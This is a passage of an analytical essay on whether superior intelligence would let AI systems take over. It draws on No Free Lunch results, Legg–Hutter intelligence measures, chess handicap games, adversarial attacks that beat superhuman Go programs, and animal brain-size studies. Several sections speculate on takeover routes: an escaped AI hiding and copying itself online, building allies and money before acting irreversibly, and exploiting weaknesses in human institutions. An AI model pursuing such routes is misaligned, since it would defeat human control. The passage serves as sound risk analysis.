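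*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) also provides experimental evidence. The researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks, rearranged them as pictures, and gave them to neural networks designed for image recognition. The networks still learned from the data, although it had no visual structure. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, favoured simple number sequences over complex ones, as did untrained language models. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real datasets and neural networks share a bias toward simplicity, so one learner can do well in many fields.

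Wolpert and Macready had anticipated part of this reply. They argue that the existence of structure is no reason to trust a particular algorithm, because the algorithm has to match that structure. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, illustrates the point with two scientists. One picks the method that has best predicted held-back data, and the other picks the worst. Averaged over all possible problems, they do equally well. Everyone prefers the first scientist's approach, but that preference rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to state formally.

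The standard reply still seems right about takeover. The theorem would make people no better than random guessing too, so it gives no reason to expect people to beat AI. The point about matching still holds. Developers train AI systems on data from this world, so a good match is unsurprising, but it will be closer for programming than for activities that leave few records. Goldblum and colleagues show that a match can extend surprisingly far across datasets, but their datasets did not include opponents who change their behaviour to win.

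Two algorithms can also have equal averages when, as Wolpert and Macready note, one does much better on a few problems and slightly worse on many others. If a pivotal environment were among those few, the average would be a poor guide to who ends up in control.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so Legg and Hutter's formula requires a "reference machine", the imaginary computer on which K is measured. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. A change of this kind is harmless for many purposes, but in this formula ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

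Leike and Hutter later showed how badly the choice of reference machine can distort the measure. Their 2015 paper, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describes an environment that gives an agent no reward forever if its first action is the one AIXI would take, and maximum reward forever otherwise. They choose a reference machine that puts nearly all the weight on this environment, so AIXI scores close to zero. By a similar method, they can give any computable agent, even one that does nothing, a score close to the maximum.

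Leike and Hutter accept that these machines are unnatural. Legg and Hutter had expected that swapping one simple machine for another would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and they may well be right. But it is hard to say which machines count as natural. Leike and Hutter describe one attempt to answer this mathematically, which failed because it depended on a solution that does not exist.

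Leike and Hutter also have a result about general superiority that does not use weights. For any two agents that behave differently at some point, they construct an environment that leads both agents to that point, then rewards the first agent's choice forever and never rewards the second's. The first agent does better in that environment, however badly it does in others. Since this works for any pair, no agent is at least as good as another in every computable environment and better in some. Even AIXI is not superior to a program that does nothing, if superiority requires doing at least as well in every computable environment.

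"Better in every environment" can therefore only mean better in every environment on some shorter list, and anyone who claims general superiority for AI needs to say which environments are on it. No environment on Earth is as perverse as Leike and Hutter's constructions, but some institutions give more weight to what kind of agent someone is than to their abilities. For example, an AI system can't win an election that is open only to human candidates, however good it is at politics. It would have to work through a human candidate or get the rules changed, and both are different contests from the original election.

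### How Google DeepMind uses the score

Legg and Hutter co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report published in June 2026 by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They and their colleagues use the score as inspiration for informal definitions, and say that they don't mean it literally. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is roughly as capable as a median human at most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that exceeds large groups of human experts in virtually all areas of human activity.

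Genewein and colleagues define ASI as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, while needing perhaps a tenth of the time. This is a definition of general superiority, and it is more demanding than a comparison with individual specialists. But they limit the imaginary experts to the technology of 2010, because people become more capable as their tools improve and the standard would otherwise keep rising. In a real struggle for control, defenders would have newer tools, so a system could qualify as ASI and still face defenders much stronger than the experts in its definition.

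According to the report, the score rises smoothly with computing power when the algorithms are ideal. The capabilities of a real system may still be jagged, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, and progress may be just as uneven. Even AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. A more specialized algorithm may beat it on a particular set of tests, and AIXI is certain to outperform that algorithm only when the set is broad enough.

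Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which grow with computing power:

- It can take in and produce information much faster, for example by reading several books in seconds.
- It can think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once.
- It can hold more in working memory and memorize much more.
- It can move from one computer to another.
- It can be copied exactly, including everything it has learned.
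- Its copies can share their experience directly.

They calculate that if recent trends continued for ten years, effective computing power would grow by a factor of about 10 billion. For every AI system that can run today, developers could then run more copies than there are people. This supports Karnofsky's argument from numbers, though the trends may not last and developers might use the extra power for larger models instead.

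A second table lists limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. Physics limits how fast information can travel and sets a minimum on the energy a computation needs. Some problems require too much computation, and others are logically impossible to solve. Measurements are never perfectly precise. Experiments on organisms, economies and societies must run in real time unless accurate simulations can replace them. Building things takes time, energy and materials. According to the paper, such limits do not settle whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as cure ageing.

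Together, the two tables suggest that the advantage is larger in environments that consist mainly of information and smaller where progress has to wait for experiments, as in Kelly's example of cancer research. Neither table contains measurements, so they can't show how large the advantage would be in any given environment.

### Intelligence as a judgement about a situation

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) rejects the assumption behind all of these definitions that intelligence is a property a system has regardless of its surroundings. On Klotz's view, when we call a system intelligent, we are judging how it deals with a specific situation. Klotz therefore holds that we can assess the value of intelligence only relative to situations, and then applies this point to evolution.

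Klotz's disagreement with Legg and Hutter is smaller than it looks, because the term V(π, μ) in their formula already describes an agent's performance in one environment. Summing over environments turns this into a property of the agent alone, and Klotz in effect declines to sum. That avoids every problem with weights and reference machines, but it makes it harder to predict how an agent will perform in a new environment. Someone who has learned three foreign languages will probably be good at learning a fourth, and the natural explanation is something the person brings to each new language. Klotz accepts that general intelligence helps an agent acquire further abilities, and that people have used it to settle in very different habitats. A purely situational view needs to explain why success in one environment tends to accompany success in others.

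### What the score can and cannot support

The formalism gives some support to worries about AI takeover. It shows that an agent far more intelligent than any human is a coherent idea, and nothing in it makes human ability a natural upper limit. It also gives some support to the argument that a good enough general learner would overcome its weaknesses one by one.

But learning takes attempts, and an AI system that tried to seize power and failed might not get another. The theory also handles a takeover attempt poorly, because AIXI cannot regard itself as part of the world it acts in, and the original theory does not allow for other agents like it. An AI system in conflict with people would run on hardware that somebody could switch off, and might face other AI systems as capable as itself. Genewein and colleagues mention a recent extension of the theory that addresses both limitations.

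The score also cannot show that a more intelligent agent would win a struggle for control. It compares two agents by placing each in the same position and adding up its rewards, much as one might compare two chess players by giving both the same series of opponents. In a struggle for control, AI systems and people would compete directly against each other, starting from different positions and with different resources.

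## What games show about the limits of superior skill

Organizers can use board games to test superior skill in direct contests between unequal sides, because they can remove as many pieces as they like before play begins.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity facing a superintelligent machine to an amateur facing a chess grandmaster. On this view, the details of the fight are hardly worth discussing, because the amateur cannot expect to win. In 2023, the blogger titotal replied in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that an amateur can beat a grandmaster who gives up enough pieces, and ran an experiment to find out how many.

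### What a rating assumes

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. A master has a rating of about 2200, and the top player, Magnus Carlsen, had 2853 at the time of the experiment. If A has rating Ra and B has rating Rb, then A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give E = 0.5. A lead of 400 points makes the exponent −1, so E = 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. If A is 400 points above B, and B is 400 points above C, the odds are 100 to 1 in A's favour against C, and A should score about 0.99.

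The formula therefore assumes that contests are transitive, meaning that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. No set of ratings can describe three players if A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, because A's rating would have to be higher than itself. An ordinary rating also describes games from the standard starting position, so it does not measure how well a grandmaster would play without a queen.

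### Chess with missing pieces

titotal's own rating was about 1100. The opponent was Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3549. The formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million in a normal game, and titotal thought the real chance was probably lower. The games with pieces missing went very differently.

| Removed from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | Lost only 1 game in 10 |
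| Two bishops | Lost, won, lost, won |
| Rook | First draw after about 20 games, first win about 30 games later |
| Knight | Lost every game |

A score of 90% corresponds to a rating lead of about 380 points, so the missing queen was worth roughly 2,800 rating points to titotal. Against Stockfish, titotal tried to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns, titotal began with 39 points of material against 30. After both sides had lost all their bishops and knights, the count was 27 against 18. This increased titotal's material lead from 30% to 50% and left Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with.

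The missing rook helped much less, because a rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game. By the time titotal could use the extra rook, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. Humanity might also use its much larger resources too late if governments spent months deciding whether they were under attack.

The value of extra material also depends on the player's skill. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title just below grandmaster), about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

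titotal concludes that some difference in resources will defeat any amount of intelligence, but admits that chess cannot show how large the difference would have to be in a war with AI.

### Engines trained to play from behind

Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent for this purpose. Several readers explain in the LessWrong discussion of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* that it looks for the best move against a perfect opponent. When it is a queen down, every move loses against such an opponent, so its search does little to favor moves that would confuse a weak one. One reader compares it to an AI that never sends dangerous instructions to a biology laboratory because it assumes the staff would understand what they were making. Good human players do better. Grandmaster Aman Hambleton reached a rating of 2100 on chess.com while deliberately giving up his queen for a pawn near the start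 of every game.

Volunteers from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess project, have since built programs for playing with missing pieces. The project's ordinary neural networks were bad at this, and one that started without its bishops played as though they were still on the board, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). Networks trained for particular handicaps were much stronger, according to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. One of them played without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and still won 14 games out of 18, with two draws, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, lost a fast match at the same handicap by 14 to 2. He then lost another by 9.5 to 4.5 when the network played without a rook, Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy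 with Leela*.

The program's most impressive results come from games at a handicap of a queen for a knight. In March 2026 the project offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat it over 30 games at that handicap. Grandmasters, international masters and one strong national master played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest players at this speed, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Beating the program took more than 70 moves on average, which gave the human many chances to make a mistake.

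In *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington and Kaufman, 2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that such fast games prove little because people make silly errors in them. Kaufman agreed that the program's rating would be several hundred points lower in slow games. A November 2025 event at a club in Jerusalem was a better test, because the players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. The program played at its usual fast speed, with up to 12 games running at once. In the 31 games it started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 2025). It therefore scored 71% against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 155 points, so the program played like someone rated 2321, a strong amateur standard.

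In fast games with the same rook missing, the program had scored 75% against some of the world's top 50 players, which corresponds to a rating of 2909. Its rating was nearly 600 points lower with the slower clock. The program, pieces and rules were otherwise the same, but people had time to think. This had a larger effect than one would expect from a single rule change, judging by the gap between a master and Carlsen. Winning still took hard work, since nobody won in Jerusalem with an accuracy below 97% on the website's own measure.

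These results correct titotal's experiment but don't overturn its conclusion. An amateur rated 1100 could beat Stockfish when given an extra queen, but a person now needs to be close to international master standard to break even with the specialized program at that handicap in fast games. Stockfish, the strongest program from the normal position, therefore played a bad position much less well than a program can. An AI system that had only done ordinary work might also be bad at fighting from a weak position, though training might fix that quickly. Even so, the specialized program can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. It lost to Xiong, and it would lose to many others if they had more time.

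### Whether life is more forgiving than chess

Readers on LessWrong disagree about what this implies for a conflict with AI. One argues that skill matters little in noughts and crosses because there are so few possible moves, that it matters more in chess because there are more, and that life has vastly more than chess. The reader thinks people go through life like a four-year-old playing a third game of chess and forgetting half the rules. If that is right, intelligence should matter far more in life than in chess.

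Another reader replies that the outcomes of real actions are very uncertain, so greater intelligence may help only on average over a long time, whereas a struggle for world domination might happen only once. This is a fair point, but a good poker player also faces uncertainty and can reduce it by playing many hands for small stakes before risking everything. An AI system might likewise make many small gains before doing anything irreversible.

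Chess also forces the weaker side to start fighting on the first move. An AI system with few resources could hide, make allies and collect money until it was ready. Several readers therefore think titotal considers the wrong scenario, in which people discover a hostile AI early and unite against it. A fast AI would also gain less from its speed in chess than elsewhere, because it has to wait for its opponent to move. On the other hand, chess players cannot change the rules when they are losing. One reader argues that if an enemy flooded a country with forged banknotes, the government could use tax and bank records to restore people's savings, and then issue new notes.

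None of these differences makes life more or less forgiving than chess overall. Hiding and speed probably help most on computer networks, while the power to change the rules helps whoever runs the government, at least until somebody corrupts or replaces it. We therefore can't use chess to work out how much intelligence would make up for a given lack of resources in every environment. But chess does refute the idea that a large enough lead in skill wins from any starting position.

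### Contests that go round in a circle

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but paper beats rock. Elo ratings cannot describe non-transitive contests like this one. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) proposes splitting a table of results into a part that ratings can explain and a cyclic part.

Suppose A scores 85% against B, B scores 76% against C, and C scores 64% against A. The Elo formula converts these scores into leads of 300, 200 and 100 points. If ratings explained everything, the three leads would add up to zero, because the circle ends with the player it started from. They add up to 600 instead. Dividing this equally among the three pairings gives each a cyclic part of 200 points, and ratings explain the rest.

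| Pairing | Lead | Part explained by ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| B against C | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| C against A | 100 | −100 | 200 |

A is rated 100 points above both B and C, so it should score 64% against C, but it scores only 36%. Choosing the highest-rated player to face C would therefore be a mistake.

How common such cycles are matters for takeover, because if they are common at every skill level, a system could be superior to people on average and still lose to the right opponent. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) argues that cycles are concentrated at middling skill. It compares a game to a spinning top whose height represents skill and whose width represents the amount of cycling. The top is wide in the middle because players there have many styles, each of which beats some styles and loses to others.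 It narrows to a point near perfect play, where a better player beats nearly everyone below. This supports the idea of general superiority, because it suggests that a sufficiently skilled system would have no opponent whose style reliably beats it.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Experiments on Go have since shown that a program can be far better than any human and still be part of a circle in which each player beats the next. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. This took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

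The adversary won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that was much stronger than the best human players. This version explored 4,096 possible continuations to choose each move. When it explored 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. Amateurs beat the adversary easily. No single rating can describe it, because a 97% score against KataGo would put it about 600 Elo points above KataGo, but its games against people would put it below ordinary amateurs.

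Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. *Human games*, a collection of the game records, shows that he won 14 of 15 games against a leading program based on KataGo. He even won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo's developer then added positions of this kind to its training. The original adversary stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the developer's defence and two others, and trained a new adversary against each.

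- Extra training on positions from the attacks. The adversary won 56% of games against the KataGo network of May 2024, even when KataGo explored 65,536 continuations per move.
- Nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns to improve. A new adversary won 81% of games, using less than 5% as much computing power as the defence. This fell to 4% when KataGo explored eight times as many continuations, but a different adversary won 42% even at 65,536.
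- A new program with a different kind of neural network. The adversary won 78% of games.

Most of these attacks were new versions of the ring. People see only slight differences between them and can defend against all of them after a short explanation, but each new version beat the programs again. The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

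The results are compatible with Czarnecki's spinning-top picture, which concerns players close to perfection. KataGo is far above human level, but the best human may be far from perfect play, so a program could be far above people without being near the narrow end of the top. The same could be true of an AI system that was better than people at strategy or business. Even within one game, its superiority might depend on facing the kind of opponents it had trained against.

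This is only partly reassuring, because the adversary needed unlimited practice against a copy of its victim, and the victim did not learn between games. Developers can run copies of their own AI systems and search for weaknesses in advance, an advantage gorillas never had over us. But an escaped hostile system might change itself, or notice the trick after losing once. AI systems could also use the method against people, since copies of software are easy to practise on and many human institutions change their habits slowly.

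### How far ahead anyone can see

Skill at planning helps less when nobody can predict what will happen. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially, so even a very accurate forecast eventually becomes useless. This fits Katja Grace's point that some tasks leave little room for superior intelligence to help.

Suppose errors double every two days, and a forecast is worthless once its error is as large as the normal range of the weather. If people can measure today's weather to within a thousandth of that range, their forecasts last for

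2 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 20 days

An AI system with measurements a thousand times more accurate, and an equally good model of the atmosphere, could forecast for

2 × log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 40 days

A thousandfold improvement extends the forecast by 20 days, and another would add only 20 more. To forecast a year ahead, the system would need an initial error of about one part in 10⁵⁵, which no instrument could achieve. Between day 20 and day 40, however, its advantage would be enormous. On day 25 its error would still be below 1%, while people's forecasts would be no better than guesses.

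Nobody knows how quickly errors double in wars or politics, or whether they grow that regularly, so we can't use the calculation to work out how far ahead a superintelligence could plan a takeover. But it suggests that a plan that depends on a long chain of exact predictions would probably fail, however intelligent the planner is.

A planner can often do without such predictions. One of the LessWrong readers suggests that controlling the whole planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it a year ahead. A driver likewise reaches the next town by steering all the way, without predicting every gust of wind. But to correct its plans as events unfold, an AI system would need up-to-date information and some means of acting on it, and a system starting from a weak position might have little of either.

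## Intelligence and success among animals

The comparison between people and gorillas uses a single pair of species, and other pairs give different results. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on LessWrong, notes that chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, which sometimes kill them. Chimpanzees are probably more intelligent than either, but they do not control the forest. The post's author, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the most intelligent animal in an area rules the others.

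The question of whether intelligence brings success has different answers depending on what counts as success:

- survival of individuals, meaning how long an animal is likely to live
- persistence of a lineage, meaning how long a species or a group of related species lasts before it dies out
- power over rivals, meaning how far one species decides what happens to another

Power over rivals is the only kind of success that bears directly on takeover, because an animal can live for a long time without controlling anything. But biologists have much better data on deaths and extinctions, and can at least use it to test whether general intelligence helps an animal in unfamiliar surroundings.

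### Whether larger brains keep animals alive

Biologists can't give intelligence tests to thousands of wild species, so they usually use brain size relative to body size. A cow's brain is much heavier than a crow's mainly because the cow is a much heavier animal. Relative brain size is a crude measure, but species with larger brains for their body size tend to learn and invent more.

*Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol, Székely and colleagues, 2007) compared yearly death rates in 303 wild populations from 224 bird species. Adults died less often in species with larger brains for their size. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Big brains better for birds* (2007), some cockatoos have brains three to four times as large as those of willow ptarmigan and spruce grouse of about the same weight. Between 6% and 12% of cockatoos die each year, compared with about 35% of willow ptarmigan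 and 50% of spruce grouse. At constant rates, a cockatoo with a yearly risk of 10% would have about a 35% chance of living another ten years, compared with about 0.1% for a spruce grouse.

Brain size can't explain all of that gap, because cockatoos and grouse also differ in climate, diet and predators. The full analysis is better evidence than the examples, since it covers many species and accounts for region and ancestry. Primates show a similar pattern. According to *Slowly but Surely*, young primates survive better in species with larger brains, and brain size has about twice as strong an effect as body weight.

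The benefit of a larger brain can depend on how dangerous the surroundings are. *Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey* covers 486 small birds at 336 sites in Finland, where pygmy owls hunt them in winter. Birds with larger heads escaped the owls more often, but only when the risk from owls was high.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

People have released mammals in many places where their species had never lived. These releases are a fairly good test of the claim that a general learner can cope with new environments, since the animals have to find unfamiliar food and avoid unfamiliar predators. In *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008) collected records of 446 releases, of which 343 (77%) produced a lasting population. Species with larger brains relative to their bodies were more likely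 to succeed, even after the researchers allowed for region, ancestry and the number of animals released. Brain weight alone did not predict success.

The number of animals released predicted success even more clearly than brain size did. A small group can die out through bad luck alone, however well each animal copes. The finding gives a little support to Karnofsky's view that numbers can matter as much as individual ability. More than three-quarters of the attempts succeeded, so success can hardly have required an exceptional brain.

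Results for other groups of animals are mixed. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* reports that, among 247 bird species, those that invented more new behaviours were more likely to settle in a new region. *Smart Moves* reports that, among amphibians and reptiles, larger brains helped newcomers in six of the world's seven major regions. In Australasia, species with smaller brains did better, perhaps because food is scarce there and a large brain uses a lot of energy. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no sign that larger brains helped parrots establish themselves in the United States, where only the time since a species first arrived clearly mattered.

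Birds that reached remote islands without human help did not come from especially large-brained families. They include pigeons and rails as well as crows and parrots. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* concludes that their larger brains mostly evolved after they arrived. Reaching an island is a different problem from living on one, and may depend more on strong winds than on a good memory.

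These studies support a weak form of general superiority. Larger brains tend to help mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians establish themselves in many new environments, though there are exceptions. This tendency does not show that intelligent newcomers displace the species already living there.

### What a better brain costs

Many animals have very little intelligence, which suggests that it has drawbacks or doesn't help in every environment. The human brain, for example, is about 2% of the body's weight but uses nearly 20% of its energy. Breeding experiments show some of the other drawbacks.

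*The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) describes guppies bred for either large or small brains. Large-brained females did better in a learning task, although Healy and Rowe dispute that this shows larger brains improve learning. The large-brained fish also had 19% fewer offspring. If nothing else differed, their offspring would need to be about 23% more likely to survive to make up for this (1 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 1.23). Large-brained guppies do survive better among predators, so a larger brain may be a net advantage in streams with many predators and a net disadvantage in safer ones.

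*The quick are the dead* reports that fruit flies bred to learn better lived shorter lives and competed less well as larvae. Flies bred for better long-term memory coped worse with drying out. The paper's own subjects were pheasants released into the wild, and those slow to reverse something they had learned lived longer. An animal that quickly abandons an old habit will do well if the world has really changed, but it may do badly if the change was only a coincidence.

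These drawbacks vary between species. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps that researchers bred to learn quickly. In comfortable laboratory conditions, they lived as long as ordinary wasps and produced as many eggs. Their learning advantage faded after the selective breeding stopped, which suggests that fast learning had a small disadvantage.

Kelly's claim that trade-offs prevent any design from being best at everything therefore has some biological support, though the trade-offs vary a lot in size. AI systems also avoid several of the trade-offs that animals face. A larger model uses more electricity, but copying it doesn't require pregnancy or years of raising young.

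### Whether intelligent lineages last longer

A trait can help individuals while making their species more likely to die out. *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016) compared 474 living species. Mammals with larger brains for their size have longer pregnancies and wean their young later, and these slower-breeding species face a greater risk of extinction. After accounting for slow breeding, the researchers found no further effect of brain size in the full set of species. Among primates, however, larger brains were also directly associated with greater risk.

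Slow breeding endangers species mainly when people hunt or otherwise exploit them, because a species that raises a few young over many years can't replace its losses as a fast-breeding one can. This link between slow breeding and risk was clear among 228 exploited species. It did not appear among 40 species that suffer from habitat loss but not exploitation, though that group is too small to rule it out. Birds also seem to avoid the problem, perhaps because parents of large-brained chicks often have help raising them.

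Fossils suggest that large brains were an advantage before people became so powerful. UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes biologist Eric Abelson's study of 224 carnivore species and extinctions between 40 million and 12,000 years ago. Species with larger brains for their size were much less likely to die out, except among the heaviest tenth, where brain size made little difference. Abelson had found the opposite in earlier work on living mammals, and he suspects that human pressure now overwhelms whatever advantage a large brain brings.

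This reversal is good evidence that the value of intelligence depends on the environment, which includes an animal's rivals. For most of 40 million years, being more intelligent than other carnivores helped a species survive. It stopped helping when a far more capable species arrived, because intelligence doesn't help much against guns or cleared forests. Human intelligence could likewise become much less useful if AI systems became much more capable than people.

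### Klotz's argument from extinction

Klotz goes further and argues that nobody has established that general intelligence is valuable over evolutionary time. Judging species by technology or control over nature would favour humans from the start, because humans are good at both. Klotz judges species by persistence instead because it applies equally to bacteria and people.

Judged this way, humans have achieved very little so far. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria for around 3 billion. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs killed about 76% of all species. The survivors tended to be small animals that could eat many things and shelter underground or in water. Mammals were among them, but their brains grew larger only afterwards.

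Klotz then describes an "existential risk paradox", in which general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the existence of the species that uses it. People took about 290,000 years to invent farming, and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. Klotz believes this danger comes from intelligence itself, so even an AI with good aims could inherit it.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is less fair than it looks, because it sets the figure for a whole group of related genera against the figure for one species, humans. A group can last for hundreds of millions of years even if each of its species lasts a small part of that time. Klotz also admits that the comparison favours survivors, since many unintelligent lineages have died out.

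Klotz also treats it as revealing that studies of mass extinctions do not list intelligence among the traits that helped species survive. But if researchers did not test brain size, its absence from their lists is little evidence that intelligence did not help. Abelson tested brain size over a long period of mostly ordinary extinctions and found that it helped. Klotz could reply that an asteroid impact is a different environment from an ordinary million years, which seems reasonable. But then intelligence would help a lineage last only in some conditions, a weaker conclusion than Klotz's suggestion that its overall value might be negative.

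Even if Klotz is entirely right, that is no reason to think an AI takeover is less likely. Suppose AI systems seized control from humanity and then destroyed themselves a thousand years later. By Klotz's measure they would be far less successful than the horseshoe crab, but people would still have lost control of their future. Klotz accepts that humans dominate other species now. If intelligence does tend to produce dangers that its owner can't manage, greater intelligence would be more reason to worry.

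### Power over rivals

The best evidence that intelligence gives power over rivals comes from hominins (humans and their extinct relatives). In *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020) studied fossils of 88 carnivore species from the last four million years. East Africa once had sabre-toothed cats, bears and giant otters, and only nine of the 88 species still live there. Small carnivores died out at a steady rate, but those heavier than about 21 kg died out faster and faster as hominin brains grew from less than 500 to about 1,500 cubic centimetres.

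Forests were shrinking at the same time, so the dates of the extinctions could not show which change was responsible. Faurby and colleagues therefore used the pattern of where large carnivores live in Africa today to estimate how past changes in climate and forest should have affected them. By this estimate, the proportion of large carnivores should have stayed almost constant, but it fell steadily. This makes hominins the more likely cause, although the method assumes that today's pattern also held millions of years ago. The method also can't separate the effect of larger brains from the effects of other changes that came with them, such as better tools.

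Early hominins may have outcompeted these predators without winning many fights against them. They could have hunted the same prey, eaten unguarded carcasses, or driven predators away from their kills, perhaps by waving thorny branches. A sabre-toothed cat that keeps losing its food will eventually starve, even if it could kill any hominin it caught.

Humans later spread to the other continents, and many of the largest land animals died out. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* reports that most current work attributes these extinctions at least partly to humans, though some researchers still think changes in climate were the main cause. The losses occurred in every climate zone and were overwhelmingly among large land animals, while small animals, sea creatures and plants mostly survived.

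The losses were worse in the Americas and Oceania, which people reached late, than in Africa, where people evolved. Animals in the Americas and Australia had never met human hunters and may not have known to avoid them. African animals had lived beside hominins for millions of years, while hunting methods improved slowly. Some species had time to become wary, and the most vulnerable may already have died out, as the East African fossils suggest. So humans with much the same brains had very different effects depending on what their rivals were used to. If this carries over to AI, a sudden arrival would be more dangerous than a gradual one.

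The intelligence of the hunted animals also seems to have mattered. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione et al., 2022) compared 50 mammal species that died out in this period with 291 that survived. The survivors' brains were 53% larger for their body size when the study allowed for differences between broad groups of mammals, and 14% larger when it allowed for the full family tree. Groups with small brains lost nearly all their giant species, while groups with larger brains kept some.

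| Group | Heaviest extinct species in the data | Heaviest living species in the data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armadillos and relatives | 1.5 tonnes | 7 kg | 214 |
| Sloths and anteaters | 4.6 tonnes | 24 kg | 192 |
| Kangaroos, wombats and relatives | 1 tonne | 45 kg | 22 |
| Carnivores | 720 kg | 211 kg | 3.4 |
| Elephants and relatives | 11 tonnes | 3.9 tonnes | 2.8 |

The table probably makes brain size look more important than it was. The small-brained giant sloths, armadillos and marsupials lived in the Americas and Australia, where people arrived suddenly. Today's elephants live in Africa and Asia, where they had much longer to get used to people. Body size also predicted extinction well by itself. Still, models that included brain size explained the losses better, so intelligence probably gave some protection even against a much more intelligent enemy.

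Dembitzer and colleagues also mention a case that did not directly involve humans. According to one hypothesis, dingoes replaced thylacines and Tasmanian devils on the Australian mainland partly because dingoes had larger brains. If so, a modest difference in brain size can help one species displace another, at least when both compete for the same food. Chimpanzees and leopards compete less directly because they mostly eat different things.

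### Rivals that people cannot get rid of

People have eradicated smallpox but, despite trying very hard, have not eliminated rats, mosquitoes or most of the microbes that cause disease. Mammoths were easy to find and slow to breed, whereas mosquitoes are small, hide well and breed fast enough to replace heavy losses. These traits, rather than greater intelligence, explain why mosquitoes outlasted mammoths.

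Human power over another species depends heavily on how that species lives. In some ways people are more like mammoths than mosquitoes, since they are large, need a lot of food and take many years to grow up. But there are more than eight billion people, and they live on every continent. AI systems that had escaped onto the internet might be more like rats, because they could copy themselves quickly, hide in many places and run on computer systems that people can't do without. They might be very hard to eradicate even if they were less intelligent than people. But rats do not control the cities they live in, and an AI system could likewise survive for years without controlling anything important.

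Animals also have reasons not to fight rivals that they could beat. One reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* brings up the Hawk–Dove game, a model that the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Two animals want something worth *V*. A hawk fights for it, while a dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. When two hawks meet, one of them wins *V* and the other suffers an injury that costs *C*. If *h* is the share of hawks in the population, the average results are

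hawk: *h*(*V* − *C*) ÷ 2 + (1 − *h*)*V*

dove: (1 − *h*)*V* ÷ 2

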